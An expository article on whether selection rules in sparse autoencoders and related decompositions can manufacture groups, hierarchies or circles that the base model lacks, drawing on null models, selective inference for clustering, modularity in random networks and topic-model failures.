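# Can Routing in Sparse Decompositions Create Structure That the Model Does Not Have?

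## How sparse decompositions select their parts and what counts as an artifact

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by their internal workings. It analyzes activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. The individual entries of this vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore often fit a second model, called a sparse decomposition, that reconstructs each activation from a few parts chosen out of many. They hope that the parts correspond to features, meaning properties that the original network, called the base model,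 itself represents.

Every sparse decomposition method needs a rule for choosing the parts, and every rule affects the result. Some of these effects would appear even if the activations were random numbers. Researchers have reported that the parts fall into groups, form hierarchies, or trace out circles and other curved shapes. In each case, the structure could belong to the base model, or it could be an artifact, meaning that the method introduced it.

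### Rebuilding one activation

The most widely used sparse decomposition is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Take an activation x with d entries. An encoder first computes one score for each of the SAE's learned units, or latents:

v = Wᵀx + bₑ

A selection step g then sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves the code z = g(v). A decoder multiplies each surviving value by that latent's own direction in activation space (a column of the matrix D) and adds the results to a constant vector b:

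x ≈ x̂ = Dz + b

Training adjusts W, D and the constants over a large number of activations to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, usually by the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Some designs limit the number of active latents directly and need no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE of this type with 16 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4. The loss does not measure what the base model does with x afterwards.

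SAEs usually have far more latents than the activation has entries. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. The reason is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so additional features have to overlap, and a reading of one picks up traces of the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, projecting the activation onto direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1. Errors of that size are tolerable as long as few features are on at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and *Understanding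 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one.

When the extra latents give D more columns than rows, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that recovering the true code requires a further principle for choosing among them. In the pentagon, that principle can change how many features a method reports. The activation with features 1 and 2 on has the true code (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). But the five directions sum to zero, so (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) rebuilds it equally well. So does (0, 0, 0, −1.62, 0), because direction 4 points exactly away from the midpoint between directions 1 and 2. Under the usual penalty on absolute values, this last code has a penalty of 1.62 and the true code has a penalty of 2, so a method that permits negative values would report one feature where there are two. If negative values are forbidden, the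 true code has the lowest penalty.

### Four selection rules applied to the same scores

Suppose an encoder with six latents gives an activation the scores 3.0, 0.2, 2.2, 2.4, −1.0 and 0.5. Four common rules turn these scores into four different codes.

| Rule | Resulting code | What holds for every input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3.0, 0.2, 2.2, 2.4, 0, 0.5) | No negative values; each latent is on across one half of activation space |
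| TopK with k = 2 | (3.0, 0, 0, 2.4, 0, 0) | At most two latents are on |
| Router choosing one of two experts, then TopK with k = 2 | (3.0, 0, 2.2, 0, 0, 0) | Latents from different experts are never on together |
| Block gate keeping one block of two latents | (0, 0, 2.2, 2.4, 0, 0) | The latents of a block go on and off as a unit |

Every code below the first row has two active latents, and the pair is different each time. A researcher counting which latents fire together would record 1 with 4, 1 with 3, or 3 with 4 for the same activation, depending on the code.

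ReLU replaces negative scores with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A variant, JumpReLU, also zeroes positive scores below a learned threshold. In both, whether a latent fires depends only on its own score, and since that score is a linear function of x, the latent fires only on one side of a flat boundary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that a ReLU latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. They tested this on two-dimensional clusters, some of them too close to the origin for any flat boundary to separate them from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it could not.

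TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so a rise in one latent's score can switch another latent off. If exactly k latents are on for every input, the on/off correlations between pairs must be negative on average. When all n latents fire equally often, the average is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six latents and close to zero for an SAE with tens of thousands. Any particular pair may still fire together often. TopK therefore fixes the number of active latents per input but doesn't determine which ones fire together. Hindupur and colleagues built five clusters, each representing a concept, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents on each cluster and poorly reconstructed any whose dimension exceeded k. The equal counts are therefore not evidence that the five concepts are equally complex.

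A router adds a step before the latents are selected. The latents are divided among experts, each a small SAE, and a learned function sends each activation to one expert. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the router computes a linear score for each expert, converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and uses only the most probable expert. This is meant to save computation, since the encoder no longer has to score every latent. In the example, suppose latents 1 to 3 belong to expert A and latents 4 to 6 to expert B, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. Latent 4 is then inactive despite its score of 2.4. If a small change to the activation swaps the probabilities but barely changes the latent scores, the code becomes roughly (0, 0, 0, 2.4, 0, 0.5), which shares no active latents with the code before the change.

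This is a much stronger constraint than TopK's. If the latents are sorted by expert, a table of how often each pair fires together has one filled square per expert and zeros everywhere else, whether the input is English text or random numbers. The researcher sets the number of squares by choosing the number of experts. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) loosens the constraint by activating two or more experts at once and applying a single TopK across all their latents, so latents from different experts can fire together.

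A block gate compares small sets of latents, called blocks, by their norm, which is the length of the vector formed by their scores. If the blocks are latents 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, their norms are 3.01, 3.26 and 1.12. A gate that keeps only one block selects latents 3 and 4 and turns off latent 1, even though latent 1 has the highest score of all. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to keep the k blocks with the largest norms, and it allows negative values inside a block so that the block can cover a whole plane or other small subspace. Because the gate selects whole blocks, co-activation within a block is built in. When Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, the gate often selected the largest blocks simply because more scores make a longer vector.

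Selection by norm can produce a shape. A block stays on only when its norm is large, so the points near the centre of its plot are missing. Suppose that 256 two-dimensional blocks receive only independent Gaussian noise of unit variance, and that the gate keeps the four with the largest norms each time. The points that survive in any one block then start about 2.9 units from the centre and lie on average only about 0.3 beyond that, so they form a thin ring. But noise cannot put the points in a meaningful order around the ring. In a real circle for the days of the week, Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday, so a useful check is to label the points with a variable that the method never had and see whether they are in order.

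### What researchers report, and how it can mislead

Three types of structure recur in this literature. A group, or module, is a set of latents that fire together more often than they fire with the rest; researchers usually find groups by clustering a table of co-activations. In a hierarchy, one latent fires only on a subset of the inputs where another fires, as a "beagle" latent would under a "dog" latent. A manifold is a continuous, low-dimensional and possibly curved shape on which activations lie. Fel and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways that an ordinary SAE, whose parts are single directions, can still represent a manifold. A fixed set of latents may span the region that contains the manifold, or many latents may sit along it like landmarks. In the second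 case, the latents look like separate categories until someone orders them by their position on the manifold.

A report of any of these can go wrong in three ways.

The structure that a sparse decomposition shows may be absent from the activations. In the five-cluster data of Hindupur and colleagues, each point came from exactly one cluster, so no two concepts ever occurred together. Yet when the researchers let many latents be active, latents for different concepts fired together in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. These correlations disappeared at a sparser setting. Clustering the latents of the denser SAEs could therefore have suggested a relation between concepts that was not in the data. An SAE's design can also impose structure explicitly. Matryoshka SAEs train nested portions of the latents so that each portion must reconstruct the activation by itself. Shi and colleagues note that this nesting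 builds in a hierarchy without showing that the base model uses one.

Structure can also be distorted, meaning that it is present in the activations but the decomposition splits it into pieces or merges it with something else. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. The loss thus rewards splitting the clusters, even though they have no internal divisions. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, Makelov and colleagues also saw a position attribute with only two values spread over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. Whether structure is distorted or invented depends on what is claimed. In the first experiment, the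 two clusters are real even though the dictionary splits them, but a researcher who reported a thousand subtypes would be inventing those subtypes.

The hardest failure to notice is misattribution, where the structure exists in the input data, and perhaps in the activations, but the base model has not learned it or does not use it. Shi and colleagues describe an example from a model trained on transcripts of chess games. SAE latents at the first layer appeared to recover the state of the board with a score of 0.52, although other tests found little information about the board there. The score included pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess because every game starts from the same position. When the researchers masked those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

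Bricken and colleagues raised this possibility about their own latents in 2023, noting that an SAE trained on activations could in principle pick up structure in the training text that is irrelevant to how the network functions. To address it, they checked how the latents affected the model's output. One latent fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens where the latent was active. Subtracting its contribution made the base model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE's training used no information about such effects, so this result is separate evidence that the latent relates to the model and not just to the text. But the result covers only one latent, and a claim that several latents form a group or a circle requires testing the arrangement as well as the individual latents.

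### Why reconstruction is not enough

Accurate reconstruction cannot rule these errors out, as Gao and colleagues explain in a footnote. An SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could place latents densely throughout activation space and reconstruct every activation perfectly, but we would learn nothing from its latents about how the activations are organised.

Realistic SAEs can fail in a similar way. Korznikov and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues review, generated data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and fitted SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Two popular types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent pointing close to them (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On the same kind of data, plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and a Matryoshka SAE recovered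 0.03%. These directions were independent and had no hierarchy, so we can't assume the same percentages for language models. But the results show that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well while finding almost none of the true directions, and that the choice of SAE design can determine whether it finds them.

Fel and colleagues point out that reconstruction alone favours the largest possible blocks, so it cannot determine how many dimensions a concept has. They instead use total description length, which increases with the extra numbers that larger blocks require.

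Part of the difficulty is that good reconstruction does not establish most claims about structure. Shi and colleagues separate six levels of claim about a feature, from a statistical trace of it in the activation to an explanation that correctly predicts what the network would do under new conditions. If a rebuilt activation can replace the original without changing the network's behaviour, that supports a claim of substitution. Claims that the SAE has found the right directions and claims that the network acts on them belong to two separate levels. Reports of groups, hierarchies and manifolds nearly always concern these two levels.

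### Null models

A reported structure needs to be compared against a null model, a case built to lack that structure. Researchers run exactly the same method on both. If the structure also appears in the null model, its appearance in the real case is not evidence that it exists there.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, but it had tested many regions without correcting for their number. Comparable controls are easy to make for neural networks. The paper proposes networks with random weights (the subject of a later section), networks with only some layers reset, random rotations of the activations, and checkpoints from partway through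 training. These controls test different things because each removes something different.

The choice of null should therefore depend on the suspected error. A test for invention can use random data with the same dimension and covariance as the activations, since any groups or rings found in it can't come from a base model. A test for distortion needs synthetic data whose true features are known, so that splits and merges are visible. A test for misattribution needs to keep the real inputs but remove the learning, for example by using a network with random weights. Even then, only an intervention on the trained network can show that it uses the structure. Every null must go through the same selection rule at the same settings. A router with eight experts produces eight groups even on noise, so comparing it with a method that has no router would make those groups look like a discovery.

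Sometimes real activations and the null give clearly different results. Gao and colleagues measured how fast reconstruction error falls as an SAE gains latents, and ran the same measurement on Gaussian noise of matching dimension. According to Shi and colleagues, the error fell as a power of the number of latents, with an exponent of about −0.26 for GPT-2 small and about −0.04 for the noise. Ten times as many latents therefore cut the error by roughly 45% on the activations and 9% on the noise. This is good evidence that the activations contain structure that a sparse decomposition can exploit and that the noise lacks. It leaves open whether the latents match the base model's features, because the noise lacks every kind of structure at once, so the comparison can't identify which kind caused the difference.

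## Clustering data that has no clusters

Clustering algorithms divide data points into groups, and most return groups even when the data have none. Statisticians have studied this problem in detail, and their findings apply to sparse decompositions because clustering is a very simple form of sparse decomposition. K-means, a popular clustering algorithm, works like a router in an SAE by sending each data point to exactly one of K groups.

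### How k-means splits a single group

k-means tries to minimize the total squared distance between the points and the mean of their own group. Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so researchers settle for a good one. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe a common procedure, Lloyd's algorithm:

1. Pick K data points at random as the initial centres.
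2. Assign every point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The centre m nearest to x is the one with the highest value of m·x − ‖m‖²/2. This score is linear in x, so k-means picks a group in the same way that the router of a switch SAE picks an expert. The four steps always divide the data into groups, even if it has no clusters.

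Suppose the data come from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, which has one peak and no gaps, and that K = 2. If the initial centres are 0 and 2, the cut between the groups is at their midpoint, 1. The points on the two sides have means of −0.29 and 1.53, so the cut moves to 0.62. It then moves to 0.39, then to 0.25, and continues towards 0. With the cut at 0, each centre is the mean of half the distribution, ±√(2/π), or about ±0.80. Replacing every point with its centre preserves a variance of 2/π out of a total of 1, so the split explains about 64% of the variance even though the data have no groups.

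That percentage would hardly be higher for two real groups of equal size, each with a variance of 1 and with means two standard deviations apart. A cut halfway between them explains 68% of the variance. A cut through the middle of a uniform distribution, which has no groups either, explains 75%.

### Testing groups on the data that defined them

A researcher might try to confirm the two groups with a t-test. With 100 points from the normal distribution, 50 on each side of the cut, the group means differ by 1.60. The standard deviation within each group is 0.60, because each group contains only half of the distribution. The standard error of the difference is 0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.12, so t is about 13 and the p-value is below 10⁻²⁰. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because t grows with the square root of the sample size and would be about 132 with 10,000 points.

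The t statistic is calculated correctly but compared with the wrong distribution. The t distribution describes how far apart the means of two groups fall by chance when the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the values. Here the groups were formed from the values, so no high value could end up in the low group. In the simulations in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the standard test rejected a true null hypothesis of equal means 85% to 100% of the time. A valid test at the 5% level does so at most 5% of the time.

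Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured the same problem using confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. Intervals that should have contained the true difference 90% of the time did so only 37% of the time when the data had no signal, 86% with a medium signal and 91% with a strong one. The standard method therefore works when the clusters are obvious but not when there may be none, which is when a researcher most needs a test.

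Finding the cut on one half of the points and running the t-test on the other half doesn't help, because the new points still need group labels. The only basis for a label is the point's own value, so positive points go to one group and negative points to the other. With 100 new points, t is about 13 again. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated this failure on 2,000 simulated data sets, labelling each new point according to its three nearest neighbours in the first half. Testing clusters of activations on held-out text has the same weakness if the new activations are labelled by their own values.

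### Correcting for the clustering step

Gao, Bien and Witten also developed a valid test. They kept the distance between the two cluster means as the test statistic but compared it only with distances from data sets on which the algorithm returns these same two clusters. Their p-value is the probability, if the true means are equal, that the distance in such a data set is at least as large as the observed one.

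To compute it, they vary only the distance between the two cluster means, holding fixed the shape of each cluster, the direction of the line between the means, and all other points. They then work out how far the two clusters can move together or apart before the algorithm returns different clusters. In one of their examples, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm still returned the same clusters down to a distance of 2.8. The p-value is the probability that pure noise gives a distance of at least 4, given that it gives at least 2.8.

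The same reasoning applies to the split normal distribution, if we assume that the variance is known to be 1. The 100 points are so dense near 0 that the two halves can move only about 0.025 closer, on average, before a point crosses the cut and changes group. These clusters could therefore appear only if the distance was at least about 1.57. Given that minimum, a distance of 1.60 is unremarkable, and the corrected p-value is about 0.37.

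To check the error rate, Gao, Bien and Witten generated data sets of 150 points from a single Gaussian distribution, in 2, 10 or 100 dimensions and with three noise levels. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. They stopped merging at three clusters. They tried four definitions of similarity and generated 2,000 data sets for each setting. The corrected p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold gives 5% false positives.

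In their most telling comparison, they clustered 600 real memory T cells, all of the same known type, by the activity of 500 genes and again stopped at three clusters. The standard test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters, while the corrected values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70, none of them significant. They then clustered a mix of 200 memory T cells, 200 B cells and 200 monocytes. The three clusters matched the cell types almost exactly, and the differences between them remained significant after correction, with p-values no larger than about 5 × 10⁻²⁸.

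The corrected test can also miss real differences. On measurements of 107 female penguins, it rightly found no significant difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, against 0.004 for the standard test). But it gave p-values above 0.05 for three of the five pairs of clusters that contained different species. A large corrected p-value is therefore weak evidence that two groups are the same.

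The original test requires a known noise variance or full covariance matrix. Chen and Gao removed this requirement in October 2026. They centre the points of the two clusters and factor the resulting matrix into two parts. One part carries the sample covariance. If all the points share one mean, the distribution of the other part does not depend on the true covariance. The test redraws only this second part and compares the observed clusters with the draws that reproduce them. It still assumes independent Gaussian observations, but activations are not independent because neighbouring tokens in a document influence each other's activations.

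Other recent methods add random noise. In data thinning, which Neufeld and colleagues review, the researcher uses noise to split every value into two independent parts that add up to the original. One part determines the point's group, and the other is used in the test. In the normal example, a point's group would then carry no information about the value in the test, so the usual t-test would be valid. Splitting the sample does not achieve this. Thinning requires a known type of distribution and, for Gaussian data, a known variance. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) extends the splitting of values to counts with many excess zeros, and its p-values after k-means controlled false positives in simulations with up to 50 variables. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) instead randomizes the clustering. Its test was more powerful than that of Gao, Bien and Witten in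 nearly all simulated settings.

These guarantees depend on knowing exactly how the clusters were produced. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, warn that results for k-means or hierarchical clustering do not carry over to a longer pipeline in which researchers also choose variables, build a graph, set its resolution and merge groups. They add that even a fresh sample can't fully repair a claim that researchers picked from many candidates. Studies that train an SAE, compute a co-activation table and then search it for groups use this kind of longer pipeline.

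### Stable clusters in data with one peak

Researchers often defend clusters by showing that they are stable. Consensus clustering, a popular method in cancer genomics, repeats the clustering on many random subsamples and records how often each pair of points falls in the same group. The clusters look robust if nearly every pair is grouped together either almost always or almost never.

Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues, whose study *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) builds on, showed that clustering can look stable even when the data has no clusters. They simulated about 300 points spread evenly over a disc. k-means divided the disc into two, three or four regions, which looked highly stable across 250 runs on random subsamples. Chance irregularities at the edge of the disc may have kept the boundaries in place. They also generated data with a single peak but with the correlations between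 genes found in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. With K = 4, the clusters looked as crisp as those in the real tumour data.

Correlations have this effect because they stretch the cloud of points. The best cut of an elongated cloud into two always runs across its longest axis, so the clusters are stable from run to run. In a round cloud, every direction for the cut is equally good, so the cut varies. Activations are usually far from round, so agreement between clustering runs on the same activations is poor evidence of separate groups.

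Replication can mislead in the same way. Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues divided one of their artificial data sets into four clusters, selected the genes that best distinguished them, and used those genes to cluster nine other artificial data sets. The same pattern of four blocks appeared in all nine. The data sets shared correlations between genes, which were enough to reproduce the pattern.

### Modules in random networks

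Groups of latents usually come from a network, in which the latents are nodes and a link joins two latents that often fire together. The standard score for a division of a network into modules is its modularity:

M = Σₛ [lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)²]

Here L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside module s, and dₛ is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of links inside the module, and the second is the share expected by chance, so a random division scores about 0. Module-finding software searches for the division with the highest score.

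*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) showed that this search finds high scores in networks with no modules. Their example has 200 nodes and links each pair with a probability of 2%, which gives about 400 links. In a random division into seven equal modules, each module has about 8 internal links. But there are so many possible divisions that one with about 36 internal links per module typically exists. That division puts about 63% of all links inside modules and has a modularity of about 0.49, which is at least as high as the modularity of some networks deliberately built with modules.

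In large random networks, the modularity score depends only on the average number of links per node and falls as that number rises, so a larger network with the same average does not score lower. Keeping only the strongest co-activations makes a network sparser, which raises the modularity expected by chance. Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of a random graph.

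Their formulas for regular lattices reveal a problem that comparison with a random graph can't detect. Suppose 100 latents are arranged in a circle, each linked to the five nearest latents on either side. Such a network could arise if latents tile a circular manifold and neighbours fire together. It has no boundaries, yet its best division into modules has a modularity of about 0.65, compared with about 0.27 for a random graph with the same number of links. We could rightly conclude that the network isn't random, but the modules would still be arbitrary arcs of a continuous circle.

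### Reference data and their assumptions

When no exact test exists, researchers can still use a null model. The main methods differ in how they model data without clusters.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2001, compares the data with points spread uniformly over a box around them. For each K, it compares the logarithm of the remaining squared distance in the real data with its average in the uniform data. In the normal example, going from one cluster to two reduces the squared distance to 36% of its original value. In uniform data it falls to 25%, so the second cluster helps the normal data less and the method correctly chooses K = 1. But a uniform box is a poor model of data with complicated correlations. On several gene-expression data sets, John and colleagues found that the gap statistic kept rising with K regardless of the structure.

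SigClust, a test from 2008, defines a single cluster as a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the data. It simulates many such data sets, splits each in two with k-means, and checks whether the real data split more cleanly. Gaussian data do not, but the test would usually give a significant result for 100 points from a uniform distribution, because a split explains 75% of their variance, compared with about 64% in the Gaussian simulations. A significant result therefore shows that the data are not one Gaussian cluster, which is also true of data that form a ring or any other curved shape.

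The same idea can be applied to an entire pipeline by running it on matched surrogate data. John and colleagues simulate data with a single cluster and the same correlations between genes as the real data. They run consensus clustering on the simulated data for each candidate number of clusters, K, and use the results to obtain a p-value for the stability of the real clusters. The surrogates are needed because stability tends to rise with K even in data without clusters. On one such data set, the uncorrected score favoured K = 10, the largest value tested.

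They then reanalysed seven published data sets. In two of them, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, they found no significant evidence of clusters, although each original paper had reported seven subtypes. The other five showed significant structure. In a glioblastoma data set, the method found four subtypes, the same number as originally reported (p = 0.0006). Clusters can therefore pass a formal comparison even when they look no more distinct than those in artificial data.

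Matching the covariance can make real groups harder to detect, because they also stretch the data along the line between them. The surrogate has the same stretch, so groups that overlap heavily may not stand out from it. In the earlier example with two groups two standard deviations apart, the split explained 68% of the variance, and splitting a surrogate with the same variance would explain 64%. For more complicated pipelines, Bi and colleagues point to ClusterDE, which generates artificial data with one cluster and repeats both the clustering and the tests that follow. They note that its validity depends on whether the artificial data reproduce the features that cause false separation.

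### Partitions as useful summaries

A partition can still be useful without reflecting natural groups. Clothing sizes usefully divide a continuous range of bodies into small, medium and large, even though the boundaries are arbitrary. In the normal example, recording only the sign of each point removes 64% of the squared error, and it would do the same for new points. Bi and colleagues treat a partition as one way to represent variation, not as proof that a population consists of distinct types.

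They also separate two claims that are easy to confuse when using a single test. The first is that points in two fixed regions have different averages. This is true of the positive and negative halves of a normal distribution, and a t-test on new data correctly confirms it. The second is that the data come from two underlying populations. This is false here, and the t-test doesn't check it. The reply succeeds for the first claim. An SAE with a router can also save computation even if its experts correspond to nothing in the base model.

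But researchers who report groups in a neural network usually mean the second claim, and a difference between the groups in some other respect doesn't establish it. If an outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with the normal variable in the example, its average will differ between the two halves by 0.8 standard deviations, even though the relationship is smooth. The points near the boundary are more informative. If the groups were separate, there should be few points there, or the outcome should change abruptly across the boundary. In the example, points at −0.05 and 0.05 belong to different clusters but are far closer to each other than to their own centres.

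## Topic models that split and merge known topics

Topic models look for themes in a collection of texts. They resemble SAEs more closely than k-means does because they let each document belong to several groups. Researchers have also tested them on artificial texts whose topics the researchers chose. These texts contain real topics, so the models' typical error is to split or merge them.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

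The most widely used topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which dates from 2003. It ignores word order. A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document is a mixture of topics. LDA assumes that every document arose in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic shares, which sum to 1, at random from a Dirichlet distribution.
2. For each word position, pick a topic with a probability equal to its share.
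3. Pick a word according to that topic's list of probabilities.

Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues (2015), in *High-Reproducibility and High-Accuracy Method for Automated Topic Classification*, give the example of a document that is 90% biology and 10% mathematics. Suppose the biology topic consists of "DNA" (probability 0.5), "protein" (0.3) and "study" (0.2), and the mathematics topic of "equation" (0.5), "tensor" (0.3) and "study" (0.2). On average, 100 words of this document contain "DNA" 45 times, "protein" 27 times, "study" 20 times, "equation" 5 times and "tensor" 3 times. Because "study" is equally probable in both topics, the model attributes it to biology with a probability of 0.9, which is biology's share of the document. In a document that is 10% biology and 90% mathematics, the model would attribute "study" to mathematics with that probability.

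In practice, researchers have only the word counts and must infer the topics and shares from them. They choose the number of topics, K, and software searches for the topics and shares with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of the observed words under the model. An exhaustive search is not feasible, so variational inference improves an approximate solution step by step, while Gibbs sampling repeatedly reassigns words to topics at random, with better-fitting topics more likely to be chosen. Researchers then name each topic by reading its most probable words.

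Topics compete under the Dirichlet distribution because one share can rise only if others fall. When all K topics are equally common, the correlation between any two shares is −1/(K − 1), the same formula as for an average pair of latents under TopK. A parameter α controls how mixed the documents are. At α = 1, every mixture is equally likely. Lower values make documents with one dominant topic more likely, and higher values do the same for documents close to the average mixture.

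### Languages as topics

Lancichinetti and colleagues tested LDA on a corpus that should have been very easy. Each topic was a language, no two languages shared a word, and each document was in one language. Suppose most documents are in English, a few are in French or Spanish, and the researcher asks for three topics. LDA could find the three languages, but it could also split English into two "dialects" and merge French with Spanish.

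A topic model that merges French and Spanish and splits English into dialects can have a higher likelihood than one that separates the languages correctly. If each language has 20 equally common words and each document has 10 words, merging French and Spanish halves the probability of each of their words, which lowers the log-likelihood of every French or Spanish document by 10 × log 2, or 6.93. Splitting English raises the log-likelihood by about 0.476 per English document, because a short document uses some words more than others by chance, and a dialect that favours those words fits it better. The total gain outweighs the total loss once English makes up more than 93.6% of the corpus.

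This calculation applies to symmetric LDA, in which all topics have the same α. With documents of 100 words, the penalty for merging is ten times as large, so English would have to exceed 99%. In asymmetric LDA, where α can differ between topics, the correct answer always has the highest likelihood in this test.

In their 2014 preprint, the researchers generated 5,000 documents of 100 words in ten languages and fitted topic models with ten topics. Variational inference found the correct languages in about 20% of runs when all ten were equally common. When two languages had 30% of the documents each and the other eight had 5% each, it found them in about 2% of runs. In a similar test with realistic word frequencies, a typical result split English and French across several topics each, merged German with Finnish, and merged Swedish with Spanish. The correct model had the highest likelihood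 in these tests, but a huge number of wrong models came close. If a fifth of the documents are in merged languages, the log-likelihood is only about 2% worse. Adding documents increases the absolute gap but doesn't change this percentage.

The same errors appeared in real text. Lancichinetti and colleagues collected 23,838 titles and abstracts from six journals, in geology, astronomy, mathematics, biology, psychology and economics. Even with the number of topics, K, set to six, LDA split the large journals and merged small ones. Its accuracy was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for randomly shuffled documents. Choosing K by the likelihood of documents left out of the fitting, a standard method, gave 20 to 30 topics. With that many topics, LDA separated the small journals but split the large ones further, and the agreement between runs was only 55%.

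Journals are an imperfect guide to the true topics, since an astronomy journal contains subfields such as planets and star clusters. Some of the splits may therefore be real. The merges are harder to defend, because every journal came from a different discipline. The preprint also shows how subfields can cause merges when K is too small. Suppose half of the documents are in English, and English has two subtopics that share 90% of the vocabulary. With one topic too few, LDA separates the subtopics and merges two other languages if those two together make up less than 2.6% of the corpus.

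The researchers' own method, TopicMapping, first builds a network by linking words that occur together more often than they would if words were shuffled across documents. It then looks for groups in this network and uses them as the starting point for a topic model. On the six journals it reached an accuracy of 0.92. It also solved the language test perfectly, but that test suits it unusually well, because words from different languages never occur together and so the network already separates by language.

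### How the prior shapes the result

The Dirichlet distribution is a prior, an assumption about topic shares that the researcher makes before seeing the text. *A new evaluation framework for topic modeling algorithms based on synthetic corpora* (Shi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019) found that the prior's default settings could determine the structure that a corpus appeared to have. Its synthetic documents mixed ten topics, and the topics also shared words. With default settings, two programs got this structure wrong. A Gibbs sampling program reported topics with almost no shared words and put nearly all the mixing into the documents, while a variational program reported documents that each came almost entirely from one topic and put the mixing into the topics' vocabularies. The two programs produced almost identical results when given the same settings and the correct number of topics.

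*A network approach to topic models* (Gerlach, Peixoto and Altmann, 2017) describes a deeper limitation that changing α cannot remove. A Dirichlet distribution either has a single peak or concentrates at the edges, where documents have few topics. It can't describe a corpus with two common types of mixture, such as documents that draw equally on three topics and documents that draw 80% of their words from the second topic. The researchers generated 1,000 such documents of 1,000 words each. LDA failed to recover the two types, even though the software could adjust α.

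On Reuters news stories and physics abstracts, LDA again found mixtures that looked like a Dirichlet distribution. Gerlach and colleagues call this resemblance "likely an artifact". The artificial data support their suspicion, but nobody knows the true mixtures in the real texts, so we cannot tell from the resemblance to the prior alone whether it is an artifact.

Their alternative, a hierarchical stochastic block model, treats the corpus as a network in which documents and words are nodes and each occurrence of a word in a document is a link. It groups nodes with similar links, then groups those groups, and infers the number of groups and levels from the data. Its prior allows several types of mixture, and the method recovered both of the types in the artificial corpus.

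Gerlach and colleagues compared the two methods by description length, the amount of information needed to specify both the model and the data. On five real corpora, the block model's description was 7% to 26% shorter than the best LDA fit with 10, 50, 100 or 500 topics. But it was usually also shorter on artificial corpora generated by LDA. So a shorter description is a reason to prefer a model as a summary, but it does not show that the text arose in the way the model assumes.

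### Statistical fit and human judgement

A topic model can also fit the data better with worse topics. In one artificial test, Lancichinetti and colleagues started LDA from the true topics plus four spurious topics of one word each. LDA enlarged the spurious topics, which improved the likelihood but reduced the accuracy.

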